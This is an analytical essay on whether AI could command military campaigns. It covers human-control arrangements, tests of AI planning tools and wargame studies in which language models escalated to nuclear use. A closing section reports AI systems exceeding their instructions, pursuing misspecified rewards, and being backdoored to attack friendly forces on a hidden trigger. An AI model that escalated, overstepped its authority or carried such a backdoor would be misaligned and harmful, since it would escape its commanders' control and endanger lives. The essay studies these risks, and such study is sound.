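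Annett and Giordano have a more developed version, which they call Synthesized Command and Control. It requires human checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation, outputs that humans can inspect, and logs that auditors can review later. Between checkpoints, autonomy rises or falls with the mission and the risk. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, had already described three human roles, with authority that would shift between them. A human in the loop makes the decisions that commit a force or might escalate the war. A human on the loop supervises where speed matters more. A human "near the loop" shapes the intent, the thresholds and the way the system frames its options.

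Reserving decisions is the most familiar of the five arrangements. Rules of engagement already work this way, which is why the commander in the blockade case can't order strikes on the mainland by herself. But someone has to recognise which decisions are reserved. If the AI does this, a mistake in classifying a decision could matter more than any single order. Annett and Giordano would give humans a deeper role in high-risk situations and allow more autonomy in urgent ones, with safeguards. The most worrying decisions are both high-risk and urgent, so their rule would call for both a deeper human role and more autonomy.

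### The blockade under each arrangement

The air plan, with its out-of-date guidance, is the strongest case for giving AI a larger role. If AI only advises, human planners patch the plan as well as they can, and the commander signs much the same document as she would today. If AI drafts the plan, she could have one for the convoy's new route within hours. She could not check all 400 sorties in her forty-minute briefing, which allows six seconds for each, but she did not check every sortie before either.

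Under command by intent, the commander doesn't sign an air plan. She says that the convoy must get through, nothing may hit the mainland, and a quarter of her fighters must stay in reserve, and the AI moves aircraft as the ships move. Full AI command works similarly, except that she isn't there to notice anything odd. With reserved decisions, the AI sends out most of the plan, and she sees only the sorties on the reserved list, perhaps those close to the mainland coast. The more the AI does, the better the plan fits what is happening that night. Most mistakes would waste sorties without widening the war.

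The mainland missile sites are different because the commander has a day or two to decide, so speed matters very little. Four of the arrangements should lead to the same result, in which she drops the idea of striking the sites or asks her government for approval. They differ in how the idea reaches her. An AI adviser estimates losses for a proposal that her own officers wrote, while an AI drafter may produce a finished strike order, which makes the request to the capital look like a formality. Under command by intent, "nothing may hit the mainland" is an easy limit to write, but it doesn't cover jamming the mainland's radars, which the other side might take as preparation for an attack. A list of reserved decisions could also omit jamming.

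This decision is hardest to handle under full AI command. If humans keep only the political decisions, it is unclear whether those include a strike on mainland missile sites. If they do, the AI puts the request to ministers, and no general adds her own advice. If they don't, the war reaches the territory of a nuclear power without any human having chosen that. The rival may not care whether a human or an AI picked the target. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* reports a study with NATO's chief scientist's office, in which the researchers concluded that escalation depends on effects on the ground and not on whether a system uses AI.

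After the radar goes silent, the commander has ten minutes to decide what to do. An AI adviser could tell her how often such radars fail on their own and whether the flash looked like a launch. An AI drafter could have a strike order ready in seconds, saving the minutes her staff would have spent writing it. She could use that time to telephone the radar station, but having a finished order would also make it easier to approve the strike without checking.

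Under command by intent, she made this decision days earlier, perhaps without knowing it. If her limits ruled out all strikes on the mainland, the AI does not fire on the launcher. If she allowed an exception for self-defence, it may fire before anyone has woken her. Under full AI command, the AI decides in seconds by its own reading of the rules, and her government finds out afterwards. A misreading would be most dangerous here, because the same radar also watches for nuclear missiles.

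If strikes on the mainland are reserved for humans to decide, the AI has to wait, and the launcher will probably escape. It may then sink a ship. Anyone who favours reserving such decisions should openly accept that risk, as some human commanders would today.

### What would rivals have to agree?

An arrangement is stable between rivals if neither gains much by secretly giving its AI more authority than the arrangement allows. Each of the five arrangements would need a different agreement to be stable.

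| Arrangement | Who frames the options | Who issues the order | Time the human has | Likeliest failure | What rivals would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | Human staff, using what AI selects | Human commander | Most of the planning period; minutes in an emergency | The commander acts on a wrong or one-sided picture | To keep AI from writing or issuing orders, and to accept slower headquarters |
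| AI as drafter | AI | Human commander, by approving AI's text | A short review of each order | Approval becomes a formality | That a human approves every order, with enough time and information to refuse |
| Command by intent | AI, within human limits | AI | Days to write the intent; seconds or minutes to stop an action | AI misreads the intent, or exceeds a limit when it loses contact | Which limits every such AI must have, and what it does when it loses contact |
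| Full AI command | AI | AI | Days or weeks for political decisions; none for military ones | The war widens before any human decides to widen it | Which decisions are political, and how both AIs would obey a ceasefire |
| Reserved decisions | Humans for reserved decisions; AI for most others | Humans for reserved decisions; AI for others | Whatever events allow for reserved decisions; little or none for others | AI treats a reserved decision as routine | One list of reserved decisions, and a shared reading of each entry |

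The adviser arrangement requires the most from rivals, because it covers all the work of a headquarters and a side that cheated could plan faster in every part of it. Reserving only certain decisions for humans requires less. Two states could agree that only humans may order strikes on each other's mainland, while each remained free to let AI draft its air plans or route its convoys. They would have to decide beforehand whether firing back at a launcher on the coast counts as such a strike, because neither commander could settle that in ten minutes.

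## Could an AI run a campaign better than a human commander?

Nobody has published a test of whether an AI can run a campaign better than a general. If one could, full AI command would be much easier to defend. Armed forces have tested AI on smaller parts of the job. AI tools have drafted tactical plans much faster than people, and in one American experiment the best tool's plans were also sound more often than people's. For a theatre headquarters, the public evidence is a few classroom wargames in which AI advised human players, and a Chinese simulation with no reported score.

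| Test | Level of command | What the AI did | The humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | An army task force built around one battalion | Wrote a complete plan for 16 units | One expert, who played 15 games |
| China's "virtual commander", 2024 | All services in large joint operations | Held supreme command in simulation | No comparison reported |
| US Army War College, July 2025 | Theatre army | Advised a team of players | Officers on a course for theatre army staff |
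| DASH 2, 2025 | Tactical air operations | Matched weapons to targets | US Air Force battle management crews |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Tactical, with land, sea, space and cyber problems added | Drafted courses of action | Operators from the US, Canada and Britain |
| China's National University of Defense Technology, 2026 | Battalion | Picked out the information a commander lacked | Five military experts |

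### Drafting plans against the clock

The US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared their output with its own battle managers' work. Battle managers are the crews who direct aircraft during a fight. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had sped up planning sevenfold without adding mistakes.

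The second experiment covered matching weapons to targets, which theatre air planners also do on a much larger scale. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools made ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, along the lines of choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so it would take an expert to catch them. Claude blamed the errors partly on developers having only two weeks to build the tools.

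The official account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as the humans. Both accounts could be true if the humans made about as many mistakes as the software. But two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley also mentions a case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid, and somebody would have to find them.

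The problems in DASH 3 included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft after an attack, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy ship that had broken down and was drifting. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that humans typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

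The 48% is more surprising than the 97%, because professionals would normally be expected to produce a workable plan more than half the time. But the Air Force had deliberately made the task hard for them, as Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The operators had an hour to solve problems chosen to fall outside their training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real performance data are classified, so everyone worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar substitute data, which the humans often misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

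Some of these caveats help the case for AI. War also puts tired, junior people in front of unfamiliar problems, and software that keeps all 20 pages in memory would help them. Comparing the best of several tools with the humans' overall result is harder to excuse. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

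The Air Force also scored the plans on whether they could work, not on whether they would beat an enemy. Drafting courses of action is one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that it was "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". He also said that none of the tools was ready for a planning staff to use. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" that gave her crew a good place to start.

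The series continued in 2026. After an event in May, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the first results again showed faster decisions, although the analysis was not finished. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another exercise, which put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew to test whether people from the two services could use the same tools.

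### COA-GPT

The method of an older test is much better documented. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), of the US Army Research Laboratory, gave versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 a mission, a terrain description, a list of units and excerpts from doctrine. The model had to write a complete course of action, with an order for every unit. The battle took place in a modified version of StarCraft II, a computer strategy game, where siege tanks stood in for Abrams tanks. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

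Each version of the system wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. The human expert's average score was only 3.4% higher than the best version's, even though COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start and could do nothing afterwards. The human steered the units throughout with a mouse and keyboard. However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the human did.

But the best version had human help. After seeing a draft, an evaluator told the AI to send its aircraft directly against the enemy's aircraft. A second instruction was to leave one bridge to the scout unit and send the remaining ground forces in two groups towards the enemy's artillery. Those two instructions make up most of the plan, so the 3.4% gap is between a human working alone and one working through an AI.

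In a later paper from the same laboratory, both researchers and their colleagues argue that future operations will be so complex and ill-defined that command will still need significant human involvement (Madison, McDowell et al., 2025).

### A theatre army staff asks for a plan

The US Army War College has come closest to testing AI with the people this question concerns. On 18 July 2025 it ran a wargame about US Army Pacific for officers on its Theater Army Staff Course. (A theatre army is the army headquarters under a combatant command.) One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the wargame.

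The organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked it for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

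This was a serious failure, because allocating scarce forces is most of what a theatre commander does. Earlier experiments with theatre army staff officers had found similar problems. Wilcox and Metcalf report that language models could not calculate reliably, could not really reason about geography and lost track of information once it no longer fitted in the amount of text they could process at one time.

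Still, this evidence comes from one team and one bad plan, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it "anecdotal and experiential". They also accept that the technology has advanced since GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A language model could pass its draft to an ordinary logistics program to check whether there is enough fuel, instead of doing the sums itself. That would fix the plan, but it would not address the officer's willingness to defend a bad one.

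Other American staff colleges have used AI as an aid for students. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which AI increased the planners' output and helped novices apply doctrine. At the Marine Command and Staff College, a few students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25, according to War on the Rocks. Both cases involved officers working with AI, so they provide little evidence of how an AI would perform without them.

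### China's two projects

In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported an experiment much closer to full AI command. According to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing built a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University. The program held supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA.

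It did so only in the laboratory. Chinese rules forbid AI to lead the armed forces, and only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Jia's team modelled the program on human commanders, copying their experience, ways of thinking, personality and flaws. Such a program might be a good stand-in in exercises when generals are too busy to attend. But copying human commanders seems a strange way to build a better one, and there is no reported win rate to suggest that the program is better.

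The second project got much more dramatic headlines. In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a system from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and other outlets repeated the story in versions that do not quite agree. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says the system is meant to assist commanders. Digi24, a Romanian news site, writes that it beat experienced commanders by deciding 43% faster, but later writes that it allowed the command team to act 43% faster than before. Digi24 therefore uses the same figure to describe the AI both competing with commanders and helping them.

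The second is much more likely to be right. The researchers compared the system with five experts, who averaged 12 years' service and had studied amphibious warfare, in a simulated beach landing under heavy jamming. The system mainly worked out which unanswered questions mattered most to the mission, so that the commander could send someone to find out. It also works badly for a commander with no record of past decisions, because it uses that record as its baseline, which suggests it was built to assist a commander rather than replace one. The other headline figure, over 90% accuracy, measures how well vital information was recalled despite the jamming, not the share of good decisions.

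The system seems to have assisted a battalion's command team, and to have done so quickly. A battalion has several hundred soldiers and sits several levels below a theatre command. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the system in cities or mountains.

### What cheap prediction does to judgement

Academics have made two well-known arguments that better results in such tests would still not justify replacing commanders. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made the first in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

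Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are used to predict what will happen, and judgement determines how much each possible outcome matters. In decision theory, a commander should choose the action *a* with the highest sum of p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*) over all possible outcomes *o*, where p(*o* | *a*) is the chance that the action leads to that outcome and u(*o*) is how good or bad the outcome would be. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes it cheaper to estimate p. When something becomes cheaper, the things used with it become more valuable, as cheap cameras once raised the demand for film. Cheaper prediction should therefore raise the value of good data and of people who can judge u.

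In the blockade case, software might estimate fairly well how many launchers a strike on the mainland missile sites would destroy, but it would predict the other government's reaction much less well, because there is so little data on nuclear powers bombing each other. How many destroyers are worth a small added risk of nuclear war depends on u, which can't be learned from records of past strikes. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect automation to do best where data are good and the aims are easy to write down, as in much of logistics and administration, and worst in strategy and command.

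A commander would struggle to supply her judgement in advance, through command by intent, because people rarely know how they value an outcome before they have thought of it. In the blockade case, a ban on hitting the mainland left open whether the AI could jam radars there. If she could supply it in advance, her judgement would still be as valuable as Goldfarb and Lindsay say, but nobody would need her each day.

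The other reply is based on newer AI. Unlike the narrow military software of 2022, a language model can discuss how many destroyers are worth risking, often quite sensibly, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about such choices. If predicting what a wise general would say is good enough, then judgement, like prediction, may become easy to obtain.

That reply weakens the claim that humans will always judge better more than it weakens the claim that they should do the judging. A general's view of what a destroyer is worth has authority because a government appointed her and can overrule or dismiss her. An AI might state the same view more clearly and still have no authority to impose it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore stronger on who should set a campaign's aims than on who would run it more skilfully.

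### Can past wars train a general?

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2024), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that more data and faster computers will not produce an AI general. They say machine learning works by induction, finding patterns in many past cases and applying them to the next one. Command decisions need abduction, which means working out the most plausible explanation of scarce and perhaps misleading evidence. In their view, neither kind of reasoning can replace the other. Wars are also rare and differ greatly from one another, so there are few comparable cases from which to find patterns.

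Wilcox and Metcalf take the same view. They cite Lawrence Freedman, who wrote a history of military command since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in commanders' decisions. They also describe a training course exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists had to write a US policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output, and the lead facilitator pointed out the omission at the end. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not reason beyond the material it was given.

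The example doesn't show that. The students had whatever capacity for abduction humans have, and they missed Taiwan too. The facilitator caught it because he had noticed that classes kept leaving Taiwan out once it dropped out of the news, which sounds a lot like induction from past cases. The link between China and Taiwan also has precedents, and a language model would very likely have mentioned it if someone had asked which regional interests were at stake.

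The simulated landing may also provide a counterexample. Digi24 reports that the Chinese system detected enemy movement but flagged the enemy's reserves as missing. It recommended sending scouts to look for them, and there was an ambush. Inferring a hidden force from the absence of reports is a clear case of abduction. The report is second-hand, and whoever designed the simulation may have trained the system on similar ambushes. But a theory that machines can never reason this way needs to explain cases where they seem to.

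Human generals also have few wars to learn from. Hardly any theatre commander has run a major campaign before being given command of one. They prepare by reading history, playing wargames, commanding smaller forces and spending decades among soldiers. Hunter and Bowen therefore need to show that people learn more than machines do from so little experience. That may well be true, since generals know from their own lives what fear and exhaustion do to people. But it is an empirical claim, and AI has been changing quickly. The agents of 2026 solve unfamiliar problems in software and mathematics that the models used in COA-GPT and the War College games could not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems can only repeat old patterns.

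This progress may not carry over to war, though. In software and mathematics, a computer can often check an answer within seconds, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn which ones worked. A campaign takes months, and historians may still disagree about the result decades later. This shortage of reliable feedback makes it harder, though not necessarily impossible, for an AI to learn to command, and it is the main reason developers train and test AI commanders in simulations.

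### Winning a simulation

Real battles give an AI little to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) mentions Christopher Lawrence's database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which is tiny by machine learning standards, though large by historians'. The database also covers battles rather than campaigns, and nobody can know what would have happened if a losing commander had chosen differently.

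A simulation can supply millions of battles, but it needs rules for who wins them. A classic rule is Lanchester's square law, which measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. Under this rule, doubling the size of a force helps as much as making every unit four times as effective. An AI that trains under it will learn to mass its forces, which is a good tactic only where the rule holds. A 1988 US Congress publication on one of the more sophisticated Cold War models, quoted by Gallitelli, warned that leadership, morale and tactical skill often decide battles and cannot be quantified.

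The scoring matters at least as much. COA-GPT earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and ten for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each of its own units destroyed and ten for retreating over a bridge. So losing one unit to destroy one of the enemy's left the score unchanged, and retreating over a bridge lost points even if it saved the force. Goecks and Waytowich list no points for seizing the objective, although the mission statement included it. People also chase bad scores. In Vietnam, American units exaggerated how many enemies they had killed because their superiors judged progress by it, and Gallitelli cites a study in which only 2% of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. An AI would probably pursue a bad measure more efficiently than those units did.

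Simulations also leave out much of what Clausewitz called friction, the many small things that go wrong in war. At DASH 3, staff introduced bad weather by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. The briefing papers gave the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Gallitelli cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, who found that people consistently overestimate how well weapons will work before using them in a real war. An AI or human planner who relies on such figures will be too optimistic as well, but an experienced officer has usually seen enough equipment fail to leave a margin.

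A real enemy could also deceive an AI commander. COA-GPT's opponent guarded three river crossings and flew a fixed patrol. It could not lie, or let the attacker win for a week to learn how the software behaved. Even very strong programs can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Go software trained by playing against itself can beat the best human players, but in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs, using a weakness that researchers had used another program to find. Go has exact rules and no hidden information. A state at war would have far more ways to mislead an AI commander, and good reason to spend years looking for them.

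Simulation is still useful. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, quotes a visitor who watched one of the college's wargames in 1914 and explained that officers played it "to get results and experience", rather than to see who would win. Armed forces also use simulation to prepare human generals, who then go to war without proof that they will command well. Madison and colleagues list some of the failures under human command, including the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which killed 42 people. An AI would not have to be perfect to improve on human commanders, but the evidence that it does should at least come from a job that resembles theirs.

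### A test that would change minds

A convincing test would use a whole simulated campaign lasting weeks, with three kinds of headquarters: humans alone, humans advised by AI, and an AI in command. Organisers would assign the scenarios at random and give every headquarters the same information. The opponent would be a team of experienced officers with orders to deceive. Midway through, the organisers would introduce a change that no planner had prepared for, such as an ally leaving the war. Judges would score each headquarters without knowing which kind it was, using rules fixed beforehand that counted political aims, civilian deaths and any widening of the war as well as enemy losses.

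If an AI truly beat human commanders in 60% of wargames, researchers would need about 200 games to have a good chance of telling this from luck. If it won 75% of the time, they would need about 30. These figures assume the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Thirty campaign-level games would be expensive and take a lot of officers' time, but losing a war through bad command would cost far more. The organisers should also publish every system's results, including those of the worst performers.

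Most importantly, the human teams should then get several months to study the AI's games before playing it again. If the AI kept winning, it would be very hard to maintain that machines can't learn generalship, whatever kind of logic they use. If its lead disappeared once people knew how it played, supporters of AI command should accept that the first result was due more to surprise than to skill.

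An armed force could also run an AI alongside a real headquarters. Each day the AI would record what it expected to happen and what it would order, and nobody in the headquarters would see the record until the operation was over. Reviewers could then score its forecasts against what happened and compare them with the staff's forecasts. They could not score its orders in the same way, because the enemy would have been responding to the human commander's orders.

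## Would an AI commander escalate a war or exceed its orders?

An AI that plans campaigns very well could still be a dangerous commander. It might turn a limited war into a larger one while staying within its authority, or it might exceed that authority. Most published research is about the first danger, escalation, a rise in the severity of a conflict, such as from threats to violence or from conventional to nuclear weapons. Researchers usually study it by putting language models into invented crises and recording what they choose.

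### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports 150 simulations with five models. Each simulation had eight invented nations, all run by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. No human approved the models' choices, so the models held command inside the simulation, but as governments rather than theatre commanders.

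The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario where nothing had happened yet. None de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern for predicting the jumps.

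The models differed a lot, though. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 averaged about one nuclear action per game in the neutral scenario, or 0.21% of nearly 600 actions. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear. No sensible armed force would deploy that version, but Rivera and colleagues point out that people can remove such training from a model fairly easily.

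*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president on how to handle Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group, and then on what to do after a new AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, with the same 21 possible actions.

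GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, choosing each about as often as they did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the AI weapon for targeting more often. However, the researchers had asked each model to simulate a team of humans, and it did this badly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their recommendations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well these models imitated experts than of what they would do in command.

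### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in two-player games as leaders of nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

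At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The opponent backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Reports of the study disagree because they count different things. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* applies the 95% figure to nuclear threats, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* applies it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In the preprint, both figures are 95%. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical use. Payne's breakdown by model implies that 32 of the 42 players (76%)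 used tactical weapons, so Live Science may be counting players instead of games.

Deadlines seemed to matter most. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game to the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its median peak escalation on Payne's scale rose from 175, a nuclear show of force, to 900, a level above threatening a strategic attack. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But deadlines are common in war, and a model that passed its safety tests without one might behave quite differently in a theatre headquarters.

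The rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, so never conceding may be good play rather than a sign of a warlike disposition. The rules can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 held back under the same scoring and did worse as a result.

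The game also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. Two of the three all-out wars came from this rule, as the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* discusses. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe option, but not the most severe one. Payne's rule left out accidents that weaken an attack, such as a missile failing to launch.

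A reply in War on the Rocks praises Payne's design but suggests it is too sweeping to conclude that AI in military systems will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer a counterexample. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and expected escalation because of the work of Rivera and Payne. The two states made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

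Other research suggests that a model's decisions depend heavily on how a crisis is presented. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which launching a nuclear weapon always won and nobody could retaliate. Some recommended the launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the decision. This sensitivity makes it hard to call AI either hawkish or dovish. It would also be a serious defect in a commander, because an enemy can influence the information a commander receives.

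### Do human commanders escalate less?

Human commanders also escalate and sometimes exceed their orders. In October 1950, General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander in Korea, sent American troops towards the Chinese border although his instructions reserved that area for South Korean units. China, which had already begun moving troops into Korea, entered the war in force. In October 1962, Soviet generals in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site, but Kennedy held off.

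The human experts in the Taiwan Strait game were also often aggressive. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 98–100% for the models. Even after a de-escalatory first move, 65% of the human teams took some aggressive action in the second, compared with 73–86% for the models. The margins of error in the last comparison overlap or touch, so the models were probably somewhat more aggressive, but not dramatically so.

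The fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is a poor comparison for Payne's 95%. His players started in a severe crisis, under rules that rewarded escalation, and lost nothing real when cities were destroyed. Payne also suggests that the human record may partly reflect luck, as leaders have come close to using nuclear weapons in only a few crises.

| Study | The model's role | Games | Choices | Humans in the same game |
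|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Government of one of eight nations | 150 | 27 types of action | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | A simulated team advising the US president | 80 for each set-up | 21 actions over two moves | 48 teams of experts |
| Payne | National leader | 21 | 30 options each turn | None |

Only Lamparth and colleagues come close to a like-for-like comparison of people and AI, and even their model was pretending to be people. No model in the three studies ran a theatre headquarters, wrote orders for real units or worked under limits set by a government. Payne could provide a closer comparison by having officers play his game under the same rules. If they also reached tactical nuclear use in nearly every game, the scoring would explain the result better than anything about AI.

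### How two automated commands could provoke each other

Even two cautious systems could escalate by reacting to each other. On an earlier night of the blockade, before any missile has hit a destroyer, both sides could be using command by intent, with each AI under orders to protect its forces and avoid a wider war.

1. The relief force's AI moves its destroyers closer together and switches on more radars, to defend them better.
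2. The blockading state's AI has learned that such moves often come before an attack. It disperses its missile launchers along the coast and jams the radars.
3. The relief force's AI can't tell defensive jamming from jamming that covers an attack. Waiting could cost it ships, so it strikes the jamming vessel, which its rules allow.
4. The blockading state's AI has now lost a ship, and it fires on the destroyers from the mainland.
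5. The first AI's limits include an exception for self-defence, so it strikes the launchers.

The war has reached the territory of a nuclear power without either system breaking a rule. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a similar sequence in cyberspace. One country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for hostile fire.

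Suppose one side in such an exchange answers every move with a move *a* times as strong, and the other side answers with a move *b* times as strong. Each round, with one reply from each side, multiplies the strength of the moves by *a* × *b*, so the exchange grows if that product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If both AIs are meant to reply in kind but each overestimates the other's moves by 20%, *a* and *b* are both 1.2. Each round multiplies the strength by 1.44, and after ten rounds the moves are about 38 times as strong.

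Human headquarters can escalate in the same way, but if each exchange takes them a day, their governments have ten days to notice, compared with ten minutes if two AIs take a minute per exchange. Speed would help if the product were below 1, because the crisis would calm down sooner. Both sides could aim for this by designing their AIs to reply with slightly less than they receive, but neither side can see the other's settings, and a rival can exploit a system known for restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in the games without deadlines.

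The outcome also depends on which AIs play each other. When Claude played itself, the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, although the scenario was different. A state that had tested only its own AI would not know what that AI and an opponent's would do together.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a useful analogy. That afternoon the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. American regulators later reported that one firm's program had been selling futures contracts at a pace tied to the volume of trading. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Each program did roughly what its owner had set it to do.

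The analogy does not extend to how the crash ended. An automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges then cancelled the most absurd trades. No comparable authority can halt both sides in a war, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. A hotline might let the two governments agree to pause, if they had time to use it.

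### Going beyond orders

In the Straits Times report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that an autonomous system could also malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country it attacked might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. So a state has reason to care whether a rival's AI obeys the rival's generals.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, explain how a system's aims can differ from its operators'. Its trainers may reward the wrong thing, such as hitting targets that are easy to confirm instead of those that matter. A goal that worked in training may work badly against an enemy who fights in unfamiliar ways. An enemy could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but attacks friendly forces when it encounters a particular trigger. According to the paper, researchers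 have observed such failures in experiments.

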